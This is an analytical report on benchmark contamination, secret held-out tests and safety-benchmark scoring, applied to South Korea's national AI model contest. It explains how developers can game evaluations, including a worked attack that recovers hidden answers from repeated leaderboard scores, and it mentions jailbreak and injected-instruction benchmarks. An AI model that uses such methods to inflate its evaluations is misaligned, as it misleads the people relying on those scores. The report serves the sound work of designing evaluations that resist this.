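*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) makes the best recent case that contamination leaves rankings mostly unchanged. Xiao and Cheng used results for 47 public models, including versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen1.5, on four benchmarks. Each question also had a reworded version that tested the same skill. A model that has the skill should do about equally well on both versions, so a higher score on the original wording suggests memorisation.

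The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, where 1 means identical, and no model moved more than three places. Xiao and Cheng also simulated contamination that helped half the models on half the questions. The ranking didn't change much until the advantage reached about 16 percentage points. Among the real models, 95% of the measured differences were 3.5 points or less.

Their method could detect known cheating. Their results included models that other researchers had deliberately trained on the test questions. On GSM8K, the school maths benchmark, the most heavily trained of these models fell 17 places on the reworded questions.

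This correlation across 47 models is reassuring about leaderboards in general, but less so about a tournament. It depends mostly on large differences between strong and weak models, which a little contamination can't hide, whereas a tournament compares a few teams that may be very close. A drop of three places hardly matters among 47 models, but it would put the winner of a four-team tournament last. The developers of those 47 models also weren't competing for public money on these four tests. Even so, Qwen1.5-110B-Chat was an exception, with an advantage of about 16 points on the original GSM8K questions.

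Rankings held up less well in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026), which asked 15 models to estimate the probability of events such as the Doomsday Clock moving to 60 seconds or less before midnight. Some models had finished training after an event had happened and might have read the outcome. When Douven counted only 94 questions that were resolved after every model's training had ended, the lead of the large commercial models over small ones shrank from 35.8% to 8.9%. The ranking of individual models was only moderately stable, though with so few questions some of the movement was probably chance.

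### Earlier evidence from image recognition and Kaggle

The idea that competition leaves the ranking of models unchanged goes back to research on older kinds of AI. For almost ten years, researchers competed to build programs that could name what was in the photographs in ImageNet, a labelled collection. Many suspected that the programs had adapted to the particular photographs in the test.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new test by repeating the original process. They took photographs from the same website and period, and paid people to check the labels using the same instructions. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, but the order of the programs hardly changed. The new accuracy followed a simple formula:

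*new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2*

A program with 80% on the old test would get about 68.6% on the new one, and a program with 70% would get 57.5%, so the lead grows from 10 points to 11.1. The newest and highest-scoring programs lost the least, whereas we would expect them to lose the most if researchers had been fitting their programs to the old photographs. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were probably just a little harder.

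Even so, the program that ranked first on the old test came third on the new one, and the program that had ranked fourth came first. The two had been 0.4 points apart on the old test, and both scored 72.2% on the new one. The change in order matters little to a research field, but it could matter a great deal to a company whose funding depends on finishing first.

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examined 120 contests on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. During a contest, entrants can see their scores on one part of the test, but a hidden part decides the result. Overfitting to the visible part should make scores drop on the hidden part, but Roelofs and colleagues found little sign of this. Even among the best entries, the effect on accuracy was typically below 1%. In most of the exceptions, the test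 was very small or the organisers had not divided it randomly.

The study excluded changes in rank because entrants with nearly equal scores can swap places by chance. Its result is therefore good evidence that the scores weren't gamed, but it doesn't show how often the right entrant won.

The results could well be different for language models. Kaggle's entrants had the test questions without the answers, so they learned about the test mainly by submitting entries and seeing the scores. A language model's developer gathers text from the web, which may include both the questions and the answers, and can also buy thousands of tasks that resemble the test. How much of this material gets into a model depends on the developer's care and budget, so the gains are more likely to be unequal than on Kaggle.

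### New maths problems for old tests

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) found this kind of inequality. For the study, people wrote 1,205 new problems to match those in GSM8K, a school maths benchmark. When others tried to pick the one new problem out of a set of five, they succeeded 21.83% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing. People also solved slightly more of the new problems than the old ones in 15 minutes, so the new problems weren't harder.

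The most capable models did about as well on the new problems as on the old. Models in the Phi and Mistral families mostly did worse, and the largest drop was 8%. So if a Phi model and one of the most capable models had the same score on GSM8K, the Phi model would probably have been weaker. Zhang and colleagues also tested some lesser-known models near the top of a public leaderboard. Many did much worse on the new problems, which suggests that their developers had worked on the benchmark more than on mathematics. Those developers are perhaps the closest comparison to the teams in a tournament, because they were competing for a place on a leaderboard.

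An inflated score didn't mean that a model was useless. Phi-2, which dropped by 6%, still solved more than half of the new problems.

Training on the benchmark's questions explained only part of the inflation. A model tends to give a high probability to text it was trained on, so Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each model gave to the GSM8K questions. This probability was only loosely related to the drop in score, with a rank correlation of 0.36. One of the models with the most inflated scores showed little sign of having been trained on the questions, but its makers had used artificial data to train the program that graded its reasoning. Another group of models had been trained on a few of the questions and showed almost no inflation. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers had collected training data similar to the benchmark, or had picked whichever version of their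 model did best on it.

### Giving every model the same practice

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this kind of preparation "training on the test task" and don't consider it misconduct. They studied 56 base models, which have been trained on large amounts of text but not yet trained further to become assistants. For the same amount of computing, models from after November 2023 beat older ones by about 7 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and 19 points on GSM8K.

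They then trained every model on the same practice material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 maths examples for GSM8K. The gap between newer and older models fell to about half a point on each test. The older models improved a great deal and the newer ones much less, presumably because the newer ones had already been trained on similar material.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also created the gap experimentally. They trained some of the older models, but not others, on tasks like those in the benchmarks. The trained models then led by about 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K. The lead disappeared after both groups received further training of this kind.

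Practice also changed the ranking of developers. Before practice, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 models looked clearly better than Meta's Llama 2 models and the Pythia research models. After equal practice, none of the three families outperformed the others relative to the computing it had used. A ministry choosing between them on raw scores would have rewarded Qwen for an advantage its rivals could have gained with fairly little extra training.

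The proposed remedy is to let everyone practise. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare this remedy to what happened after the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. Athletes everywhere took up altitude training afterwards, and the organisers didn't ban it.

A ministry could copy this by collecting each team's model, training them all on the same material and retesting them. It would need suitable practice data for every test and enough chips to train models with hundreds of billions of parameters. The method worked on question-and-answer tests but would need a trial on agent tasks before anyone relied on it.

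Giving every model equal practice is also open to an objection in principle, because preparing a model well is part of a developer's skill. If a team has found a better way to train agents, equal practice might wipe out the advantage the ministry should be paying for. The original score is evidence about the product as it stands, and the score after practice is evidence about the underlying model, so it would make sense to look at both. If a team's lead survives equal practice, that is a good reason to keep the team, but it makes little sense to eliminate a team over a gap that a few weeks of the same training would close.

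### What each method of detection can miss

Equal practice corrects for tuning without finding out who did it. Examiners who want to know have four main methods.

| Method | What the examiner needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Search the training data for test questions | The training data | Reworded copies |
| Reword the questions and see whether scores fall | Rewordings of equal difficulty | Training on reworded questions |
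| Write new questions of the same kind | Skilled writers and careful checks | Practice on that kind of question |
| Measure the probability a model gives to the test's text | Access to the model's probabilities | Later training that hides the signs |

The search in *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* compares meanings as well as words, and it covers Terminal-Bench 2.1, one of the nine tests in the AAII that August. So developers can run this check on the kind of data at issue in South Korea, but outsiders have to trust the result unless they can see the data.

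Rewording test questions to check for contamination takes little effort and needs no access to the training data, but the check is easy to evade. It caught none of the eight deliberately contaminated models that Xiao and Cheng had trained on reworded test questions. They could detect the contamination by adding a third set of newly written questions. Rewording would also have missed most of what Chen and colleagues found. GPT 5.1 and GPT-5.4-mini scored exactly the same when only the problem description changed, but their scores fell when the names in the code changed.

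Companies that offer a model only through their own service usually don't reveal its probabilities. *Cross-Context Verification* proposes asking the model to solve the same problem in several separate sessions instead. The answers should vary a little if the model works the problem out each time, and should be the same if it has memorised the solution. This seems reasonable for long programs, though a short problem may have only one natural solution.

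All of these methods mainly detect traces of the test itself, and none is good at detecting bought data that only resembles it. Suppose a team buys 5,000 banking tasks that imitate the test's without copying them. A search finds no matches, and rewording the test's questions makes no difference to the model's score because it never saw the originals. New banking tasks don't help much, since the model has practised every kind of banking task. The examiner still can't tell whether the model has become better at other office work.

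The best way to find out whether gaming changes who wins is to test the same ability with a different task. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did this with MMLU, which usually shows a model four answers and has it pick a letter. They instead removed the list of choices and measured which answer the model gave the highest probability as a continuation of the question. The newer models' lead fell from 6.8 points to 0.8, so they had mostly become better at multiple-choice tests and knew little more than the older ones. An examiner in South Korea could similarly take a model that does well at banking tasks and test it on insurance claims or hospital bookings, with different software. If its lead disappears, practicing banking tasks had taught it little beyond banking.

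### The Korean models after August

A change to the AAII soon made it possible to test Motif's lead. 장 (2026), in *한국 온 조지 카메론 AA 창업자 "AAII 개편, 모티프 독파모 탈락과 무관"*, reports that Artificial Analysis released version 4.2 on 4 September. The new version raised the share of private questions from 20% to 40%, added a test of office work with private questions, and adopted a newer version of Terminal-Bench. George Cameron, a co-founder of the firm, said the revision had nothing to do with Motif's elimination.

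If Motif's lead over Upstage came from practising on public questions, it should shrink on the new version of the index, which cuts the share of public questions from 80% to 60%. 장's article doesn't give new scores for the Korean models, but we can estimate how far the lead might shrink. Suppose the two models were equal on the private questions, so Motif's whole ten-point lead came from the public ones. Its lead on the public questions would then have been 12.5 points, since 80% of 12.5 is ten. With the share cut to 60%, the overall lead would be 7.5 points, so Motif would still be well ahead even in this extreme case.

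A drop of 2.5 points would be hard to interpret because the tests also changed. On 3 September, the old index gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 61 points and ranked it below Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. The next day, the new version ranked it second in the world. Motif's lead could similarly shrink because its model is weak at the new office tasks, or grow because it is good at them. The four teams may also have released newer models since August. A fairer comparison would report the August models' scores on public and private questions separately. Even this would not rule out practice on similar tasks, because such practice also helps with private questions of the same type.

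AfterQuery had highlighted Motif's results on the banking and command-line tests. If the banking test was half of the agent part of the August index (weighted at 34%) and the command-line test was half of the coding part (weighted at 24%), the two tests together made up 29% of the index. Tuning would then have had to add about 34 points to each test score to account for Motif's ten-point lead.

That would be a very large effect. In the experiment by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, practice added about 22 points on GSM8K for raw models with little preparation. A gain of 22 points on both tests would add about 6.4 points to the AAII score. Motif would still have come first without that gain, unless the bought data had also helped on other tests. But the same gain would have taken LG from last place to about level with Upstage in second.

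Any tuning by Motif didn't change who was eliminated in August, because Motif was eliminated anyway. Gaming could have changed that result only if LG gained at least 3.2 more points from it in the ministry's total than Motif did. If LG's gain came through the AAII alone, gaming would account for almost 13 of its 31 points on the index, which is hard to believe of the team that came last on it.

Gaming could still change the result of the third round. A gain of 6.4 points on the AAII was worth 1.6 points in the ministry's total, the same as the gap between SK Telecom in first place and LG in third. If the remaining three teams are as close in February and the AAII keeps its weight, one team's purchase of practice data could decide which of them is eliminated.

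## Can a secret test stay secret over several rounds?

A ministry can make bought practice data less useful with a held-out test, in which the examiner keeps the questions and answers private, runs every model on them and releases only the scores. Developers can't train on those questions, so a high score can't come from reciting answers, but it can still come from practising similar questions, as the contamination studies found.

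A held-out test works only while it stays secret, and each new round gives information another chance to get out:

- Every score that a developer receives reveals a little about the answers.
- If a model runs on the developer's own servers, the examiner has to send the questions there.
- Staff, contractors or funders may have seen the questions.
- Developers may know which kinds of task the test contains, and can practise those.

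### Working out the answers from the scores

Suppose a test has 1,000 yes/no questions. A developer that knows nothing about the subject may submit as many lists of answers as it likes and see each score. It submits 200 lists of random answers.

A list of random yes-or-no answers to 1,000 questions gets 500 right on average, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 15.8 questions. When a list scores below half, the developer swaps every yes for a no and every no for a yes, so a list with 488 right answers then has 512. After the swaps, the lists average about 512.6, because a normally distributed score is on average 0.8 standard deviations away from its mean, and 0.8 × 15.8 ≈ 12.6.

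Each list therefore has a 51.26% chance of being right on any one question. This is barely better than a coin toss, but the developer can take a majority vote of all 200 lists. On average, 200 × 0.5126 ≈ 102.5 lists give the right answer, 2.5 more than half. The standard deviation of this count is √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 7.1. The majority is wrong only if the count falls more than 2.5, or about 0.36 standard deviations, below its average, so the majority is right about 64% of the time.

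The developer now scores about 64% in a subject it knows nothing about. If the lists had also included answers to 1,000 other questions that didn't count towards the scores, the majority vote on those would be right only 50% of the time.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, simulated a similar attack, in which the developer keeps only the lists that score above half. Their contest had 12,000 answers, 4,000 of which counted towards the public leaderboard. The final list scored much better than chance on those 4,000 but no better than chance on the other 8,000. Rounding the scores would have helped only if the organisers had rounded them to steps of more than about 1.6 percentage points.

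Their remedy, the Ladder, shows a developer a new score only if it beats the developer's previous best by a set margin. Suppose the margin is one point and a team's first entry scores 50.0. If the second scores 50.6, the team still sees 50 and can't tell whether the new entry was slightly better or much worse. If the third scores 51.3, the team sees 51. The attack depends on knowing whether each list scored above or below half, and the Ladder hides nearly all of that information. In the 200-list example, the displayed score would stop at around 54%, the score the luckiest of 200 guessers could expect.

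The Ladder does little harm to honest teams. Blum and Hardt applied it to 1,785 real entries from a Kaggle contest, and the order of the top teams hardly changed. The Ladder is weaker against an entrant with several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test questions needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. This is less of a problem for a ministry with three or four teams, because it knows who they are.

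*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) presents a reusable holdout, a way to check work against secret data many times. The developer has practice questions from the same pool as the secret ones, and the examiner compares the model's scores on the two sets. If a model gets 71% on the practice questions and 70% on the secret ones, the examiner confirms only that the scores are close. If it gets 85% and 70%, the developer has fitted the model too closely to the practice questions, and the examiner releases the secret score with random noise added. A careful developer learns almost nothing about the secret questions, so the examiner can safely answer a huge number of requests. The guarantee requires the questions to be independent draws from one pool, which is hard to arrange for long office tasks that share the same files.

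#### Why this leak is small in a national tournament

South Korea's teams submit one model about every six months. With three entries instead of 200, the random guesser in the example would reach only about 52%, and only if the ministry used the same questions each time. A real developer would also find it hard to make a language model give a chosen answer to a question the developer has never seen.

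Teams get some scores between rounds. Motif received an AAII score of 44 for an early version of its model before it got 47 in August. A few overall scores reveal little about individual answers, but they can help a team choose which version to enter, and that version may have scored well partly by luck. *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard* (2017) recommends ranking contestants only on questions for which they have never received a score.

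By contrast, sending the test once to a developer's servers could reveal every question.

### NIST's face recognition tests

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests how well face recognition programs identify people in photographs. It runs the developers' software itself, so the developers never see the photographs. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) explain the procedure in *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*.

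A developer trains its software on its own photographs and sends the finished version to NIST. NIST first runs it on a small set of images, which aren't necessarily like those in the test, to check that it gives the same output as it did for the developer. NIST then runs the real test on its own computer cluster, where the software must not adapt to the photographs or contact any server. If NIST detects an attempt to contact a server, it stops all tests for that organisation, deletes its reports and may make the violation public.

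NIST lets each developer submit one program every four months to its main face recognition tests, a rule still in force in 2025. It set the limit to slow down tuning to the test data and to save computing time. A developer that entered at every opportunity for ten years would receive about 30 sets of results, though each set contains error rates for several groups of people and types of image.

Developers also need protection because they are handing over a valuable product. Under NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*, they encrypt their software before sending it. NIST promises to protect it as confidential business information and not to share it without written permission. In return, NIST publishes all results under the developer's name. A developer can withdraw without leaving a public record only before NIST receives its software,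 so it can't enter several versions and reveal only the best, as some companies could on Chatbot Arena.

These rules don't stop developers from practising face recognition, and NIST has no reason to stop them. As in DARPA's desert race, practising for the test is nearly the same as improving the product. But with a general-purpose language model, a developer can still score higher on a secret set of banking questions by training the model on banking at the expense of everything else.

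### Running a language model on the examiner's computers

In July, NIST began testing AI models in a similar way through its AI Technology Evaluation, which launched with three tests and results from one model (NIST, 2026). According to NIST's *AITE Overview*, the tests ask models to interpret images from quantum devices (641 trials), check images of genetic variants (10,000 trials) and recognise public safety events (3,000 trials). NIST publishes the scoring method and describes each task, but keeps the data private.

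Organisations can supply their own secret data for a task that matters to them. A tax office, for example, could provide old letters that it would never put on the internet. But NIST warns in its *FAQs* that nobody should expect a model to do equally well on new data and tasks, because the programme still has so few of them. For now, the programme is more useful for learning how a government can run secret tests than for deciding which language model it should fund.

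For South Korea, supplying the computers would be the easy part. LG's K-EXAONE 2.0 has 750 billion parameters, which take up 750 gigabytes at one byte each. An Nvidia B200 chip has about 180 gigabytes of memory, so five chips could hold the model, or nine if the parameters take two bytes each. Running it would take some more memory. Each team already has about 1,000 of these chips, so the ministry could set aside a few dozen for testing.

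The software would take more work. The examiner would need each team's instructions for running its model, and would have to check that the model answers as well as it does on the team's own machines, because a wrong setting could lose the team points. Agent tasks also need imitation websites, files and business software inside a closed network, because a model that can reach the internet could look up answers or send the questions out.

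Some tests use other language models as markers, and the examiner would have to run those inside the closed network too, to keep the test secret. According to Artificial Analysis, AA-Briefcase, a test of office work in the AAII, uses models made by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to decide whether an answer meets each marking criterion. The marker receives the task instructions, the criterion and the answer. Unless Artificial Analysis has special arrangements with these companies, it therefore sends parts of a secret test to three developers whose models it ranks. This is a smaller worry for a contest between Korean companies, none of which makes the markers.

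Handing over the model itself may be a bigger obstacle. A developer that has already published its model for anyone to download loses nothing, but others may fear theft. Even so, the US government has persuaded several companies to let NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test their models in classified environments (NIST, 2026). Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards so that CAISI can examine dangerous abilities. According to NIST's *Announcement*, CAISI is also working with the non-profit OpenMined on ways to test models when the model, the data or the questions must stay confidential. If such methods prove practical, neither side would have to hand its secrets to the other.

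### A more private AAII

Artificial Analysis tests models through online services, usually run by the developer or a hosting company, instead of asking for the models themselves. A private test in this setting is one that the firm doesn't publish, though the services still receive its questions. The firm can forbid a service by contract to keep the questions, but it can't easily check that the service has obeyed.

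The firm has nevertheless made a large part of its index private. In early September, it doubled the private share to 40%, saying this was to prevent gaming (Artificial Analysis, 2026). It also dropped GPQA Diamond, a well-known public science test, because the best models had almost nothing left to gain on it. A few days later, version 4.3 raised the private share to 45%. The firm replaced the banking test with a wider test of business software, which uses 657 unpublished tasks from the software company Zapier, and replaced the command-line test with a harder version.

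These were the two tests in the August index on which AfterQuery had highlighted Motif's results. Data bought for them probably lost some of its value within a month. Replacing tests may discourage such purchases more than secrecy does, because a developer can't be sure the test it is practising for will still count when the ministry decides. 김 reports that the firm intends to keep changing its tests, weights and marking methods for this reason.

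Version 5 followed in October. It gives equal weight to office work, coding, science and general ability, and adds tests of coding and of scientific work at the command line. Artificial Analysis had promised to increase the private share further. The four tests that were at least partly private in version 4.3 still make up 45% of the index, so any increase has to come from the other tests.

These tests are not equally secret. The firm counts CritPt, a set of physics research problems, as private because its solutions are unpublished, but a developer that has the problems could pay physicists to solve them. AA-Briefcase's 91 tasks come from only four imaginary projects, so a leak of one project's files could expose about a quarter of the test. The firm has also published a sample of AA-Briefcase and the prompts it uses, so a team can build imitation projects in the same format even if the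 remaining questions stay secret.

Frequent changes to the test make it harder to compare a team's scores between rounds. For example, the score of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra fell from 61 to 53 over the September changes, although the model was the same. If the ministry uses a new version in February and a team's score falls from 37 to 33, the team may still have improved its model. The ministry could find out by retesting the August models on the new version, if it has kept working copies.

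### Who has seen the questions?

A test can also leak through the people who make it or pay for it. The best-known dispute of this kind involved FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI made and OpenAI paid for. Epoch AI explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and could see them and their solutions except for 50 that Epoch AI held back.

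In a reply to the LessWrong forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI acknowledged that it should have insisted on being open with the people who contributed problems, although its contract had limited what it could say. It also said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the material. Outsiders could not check whether OpenAI kept to this.

The part that Epoch AI held back allows a partial check. If OpenAI had trained its models on the solutions it owned, we would expect them to do better on those problems than on the others. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives this comparison for GPT-5.4 Pro. Tiers 1–3 are the main set of problems, and Tier 4 is a smaller, harder set.

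| | OpenAI had the solutions | Epoch AI held the solutions back |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 problems | 42% of 53 problems |
| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 problems | 55% of 20 problems |

In the main set, the model did better on the problems OpenAI owned than on the others, and in Tier 4 it did worse on them, but Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant. An earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, had solved eight Tier 4 problems over two runs, including five that Epoch AI had withheld from OpenAI. So there is no good evidence that access to the problems raised the scores.

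This check could easily miss a moderate advantage. The margin of error on the ten-point gap in Tiers 1–3 is about 15 points, and reducing it to five points would take roughly 770 problems in each group. The held-back part is also not fully secret, because OpenAI had the text of all 290 problems in Tiers 1–3 and lacked only some of the solutions.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes an update to the test on 12 June 2026 that dealt with errors in 42% of the problems. The set now has 338 problems, twelve of them public, and OpenAI still has exclusive access to some of the rest.

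South Korea can avoid the worst of this by not letting any entrant pay for or own the test. Access to the questions is harder to control in a small country. The people best able to write difficult questions in Korean may teach at a university that works with one of the teams, or may hope to work for a team themselves. The ministry could divide the work so that each writer sees only a small part of the test, and record who has seen what. If a team then did unusually well on one writer's questions, the ministry could use that record to investigate.

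### What a losing team can check

Specialists wrote the FrontierMath problems with great care, and many still contained errors. A government that eliminates companies with a secret test could be relying on similarly flawed questions. Developers couldn't report the mistakes, as they can with a public test, because they would never see the questions. A team in the position of Motif, which wanted detailed scores and the experts' criteria, would want the questions too.

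#### Hiding the scoring rule

A ministry could publish its tests and keep their weights secret. Suppose a team has 100 weeks to divide between coding and office tasks, and each week spent on one adds 0.1 points to its score on that test. Only one test will count. If the team knows that coding will count, it spends every week on coding and gains 10 points.

Now suppose a coin toss will choose the test after the teams have handed in their models. A team that needs a gain of four points to survive should divide its time evenly, because it will then gain five points whichever test counts. A team that needs seven points can't get them on both tests, so it has to put at least 70 weeks into one, and it survives only if the coin picks that test. Hiding the rule encourages teams that are fairly safe to balance their work and teams that are behind to gamble. If all the teams think they are behind,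 the ministry may get several lopsided models.

Secret weights would also deprive the ministry of its best defence. In August it could answer Motif that it had agreed the criteria with the teams and announced them in advance. If it had revealed the weights only after seeing the scores, people would have suspected it of choosing them to suit a favourite.

To guard against that suspicion, the ministry can simply publish a digital fingerprint of the file containing its weights and questions before the models arrive. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the file, and changing even one character of the file would change the code. When the ministry later releases the file, anyone can recompute the code and check that it matches. The teams would then know that nobody had altered the rules to fit the results, although they still wouldn't know whether the rules were sensible.

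#### Publishing the kinds of task

NIST asks for criticism of its rules before a test begins. For a test of face recognition in video, described in *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* (2024), NIST published a draft plan in January and took comments until the end of February. Developers then entered one program each, received private report cards, and could enter up to two more programs before NIST wrote its public report. They knew the rules and their earlier results, but they never had the videos.

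A ministry that publishes the kinds of task in its test can limit how much teams gain from practising them by listing many more kinds than it will use. Suppose it lists 40 kinds of office work and draws ten by lot after teams submit their models. A team has time to drill five kinds, which raises its score on each by 20 points. If it had known the ten in advance, it could have drilled half of them and raised its overall score by ten points. Under the lottery, an average of only 1.25 of its five kinds will be drawn, so it can expect to gain 2.5 points. To gain more, it would have to improve across most of the list, which is roughly what the ministry wants.

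The lottery adds some luck, since one team may happen to have drilled three of the ten kinds of work drawn. The ministry could reduce this by drawing 20 kinds and asking fewer questions on each. It would also need examiners who can write and mark good questions on all 40 kinds, which may be the most expensive part of the plan.

#### Publishing the old questions

Once a round is over, its questions are more useful to the public than to the examiner. If the ministry publishes them with the official answers and each model's replies, an eliminated team can check the official answers for errors and re-mark the whole test, and so can people with no stake in the result.

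The published questions would become practice material for the next round. Every team would have the same material, including teams that can't afford a company like AfterQuery, which limits the harm. This would provide part of the equal practice that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues recommend. The ministry would still have to write new questions that differ from the old ones in more than names and numbers.

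A government may also want to reuse some secret questions in each round to see whether the models are improving. With 1,000 questions in each of three rounds, it could carry over the same 200 and write 800 new ones each time. It would need 2,600 questions instead of 3,000, and could publish 800 after each of the first two rounds and the remaining 1,000 at the end. The carried-over questions shouldn't count towards elimination, because teams would already have received scores on them and couldn't check the answers until the contest ended.

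## Can safety and reliability be scored?

Even a perfectly secret test does little to promote qualities that barely count in the result. South Korea tested its four models for safety in August, but the marks could hardly affect which ones stayed in the competition. If the seven fields of the NIA benchmark counted equally, safety was worth 15 ÷ 7 ≈ 2.1 points out of 100, and safety and reliability together about 4.3. The results 서 reported that month give only a total for all seven fields.

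A team with full marks for safety would have scored 2.1 points more than a team with none, less than the 3.2-point gap between Motif and LG. The AAII mattered far more, since one extra point on the index added 0.25 to a team's total, about as much as 12 extra percentage points in the safety field.

All four teams scored between 12.7 and 13.4 on the NIA benchmark, but an office choosing between their models can't tell from these totals whether the models are about equally safe. A team with 12.7 lost 2.3 points, so it could have scored nothing for safety and almost full marks for everything else, although there is no sign that any team did.

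Safety and reliability also counted a little in other parts of the contest. The AAII includes a test of whether models make up facts, and *Second Round of Dokpamo* (Han and Kim, 2026) reports that LG's reliability assurance system earned it high marks. A ministry that cared about safety would probably still want to give safety more points. Whether this produced a safer winner would depend on what the safety tests measured.

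### Safety tests that reward ability

Many safety tests mostly measure general ability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, showed this with 26 chat models. They combined the models' results on 12 ability benchmarks, covering subjects such as maths, medicine and common sense, into a single score. They chose the weights that best captured the differences between the models, and the score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results. They then ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A negative correlation means that more capable models tend to do worse on the safety benchmark.

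| Benchmark | What earns a high safety score | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating people of different ages, sexes and races alike | 33.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that people wrote to get round safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the answer a user prefers | −66.8% |
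| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge that could help someone make biological weapons | −87.5% |

A typical ability benchmark would have a correlation of roughly 84% with the combined score (the square root of 0.71). ETHICS and TruthfulQA therefore ranked the models much as another ability test would have. Ren and colleagues found that around half of the safety benchmarks closely followed ability. A company can raise its score on these by training a larger model and then announce the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

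If a ministry gave 20 points to tests like these, most of those points would go to teams that had already earned points for ability on the AAII, so developers would have little extra reason to make safety improvements that don't come from making a model larger. The tests would still have some value, because a tax office benefits when a model stops repeating a common misconception, whether or not its developer was working on safety.

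How a test is scored can matter as much as its subject. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose Model A assigns 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time, while Model B assigns 100% confidence and is right 90% of the time. Model A is perfectly calibrated, while Model B's confidence is ten points too high, even though it is right more often.

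The Brier score, a common measure, averages the squared gap between a model's confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better:

*Model A: 0.6 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.6)² = 0.24*

*Model B: 0.9 × (1 − 1)² + 0.1 × (0 − 1)² = 0.10*

Model B wins because it is more accurate, although it is overconfident. Ren and colleagues found that language models' accuracy had a correlation of 95.5% with their Brier scores and 20.1% with a measure of calibration error alone.

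### Does a failed task count as safe?

Later research is mixed on whether more capable models are safer. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures models' tendency to behave dangerously in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safe behaviour and a model's rating from user votes. On *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests models on how human rights apply to people's lives, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher on capability than Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from the same company, but 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm. By contrast, *LPS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer, found that more capable models were generally safer, though far from reliably so.

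Part of the disagreement may come from how tests score a model that can't do the task. LPS-Bench leaves such failures out of its safety rate. AgentHarm, which tests agents on harmful tasks, gives a higher safety score to a model that completes less of the task, even if the model tried and failed. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) counts only workable plans as safe.

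Suppose a model fails 40 of 100 tasks, does 30 safely and does 30 unsafely.

| How the test treats the 40 failures | Safety score |
|---|---|
| As unsafe | 30% |
| Leaves them out | 50% |
| As safe | 70% |

If the developer trains the model until it fails none of the tasks, and half of its actions are still unsafe, the model will score 50% under all three rules. An examiner using the first rule would report a large improvement in safety, and one using the third would report a large decline.

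The research on embodied planning found a real case of the first kind. Among the open models it examined, larger ones had higher safety rates mainly because more of their plans were workable. The share of workable plans that were also safe rose only about one sixth as fast as planning ability.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found an apparent case of the third when they ran the same 18 models through three agent-safety benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the weakest models on science questions, had the best AgentHarm score, 0.89 out of 1. It scored only 0.32 on resisting instructions that an attacker had hidden in its material, while the best model scored 0.94. The AgentHarm score doesn't separate refusing a harmful job from being unable to do it, so Llama's high score may partly reflect inability. A ministry that swapped one of these benchmarks for another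 could easily change which team was eliminated.

The survey *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) found that some safety properties improve as models grow, some get worse, and many stay flat or give mixed results. A ministry therefore needs to check each safety test it plans to use, but the four models in its own contest are too few for this. Wang and colleagues found a strong negative correlation (−0.64) between two of their safety measures with seven models, but almost none (+0.02) with 18. Plenty of public models are available for such a check.

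### Reliability over repeated runs

A model can be safe and able but still too unreliable for office work. Suppose it completes a task correctly 90% of the time, and each attempt is independent of the others. Its chance of succeeding eight times in a row is:

*0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43*

To have a 90% chance of eight successes in a row, it would have to succeed about 98.7% of the time on each attempt.

An average score can hide this problem. A second model that always succeeds at nine tasks out of ten and always fails at the tenth would also average 90%, but it would have a 90% chance of doing a randomly chosen task correctly eight times running. An office could give the tenth kind of task to its staff and trust the model with the rest, whereas staff would have to check all of the first model's work. An examiner can tell the two models apart only by running each task several times, and eight runs cost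 about eight times as much as one.

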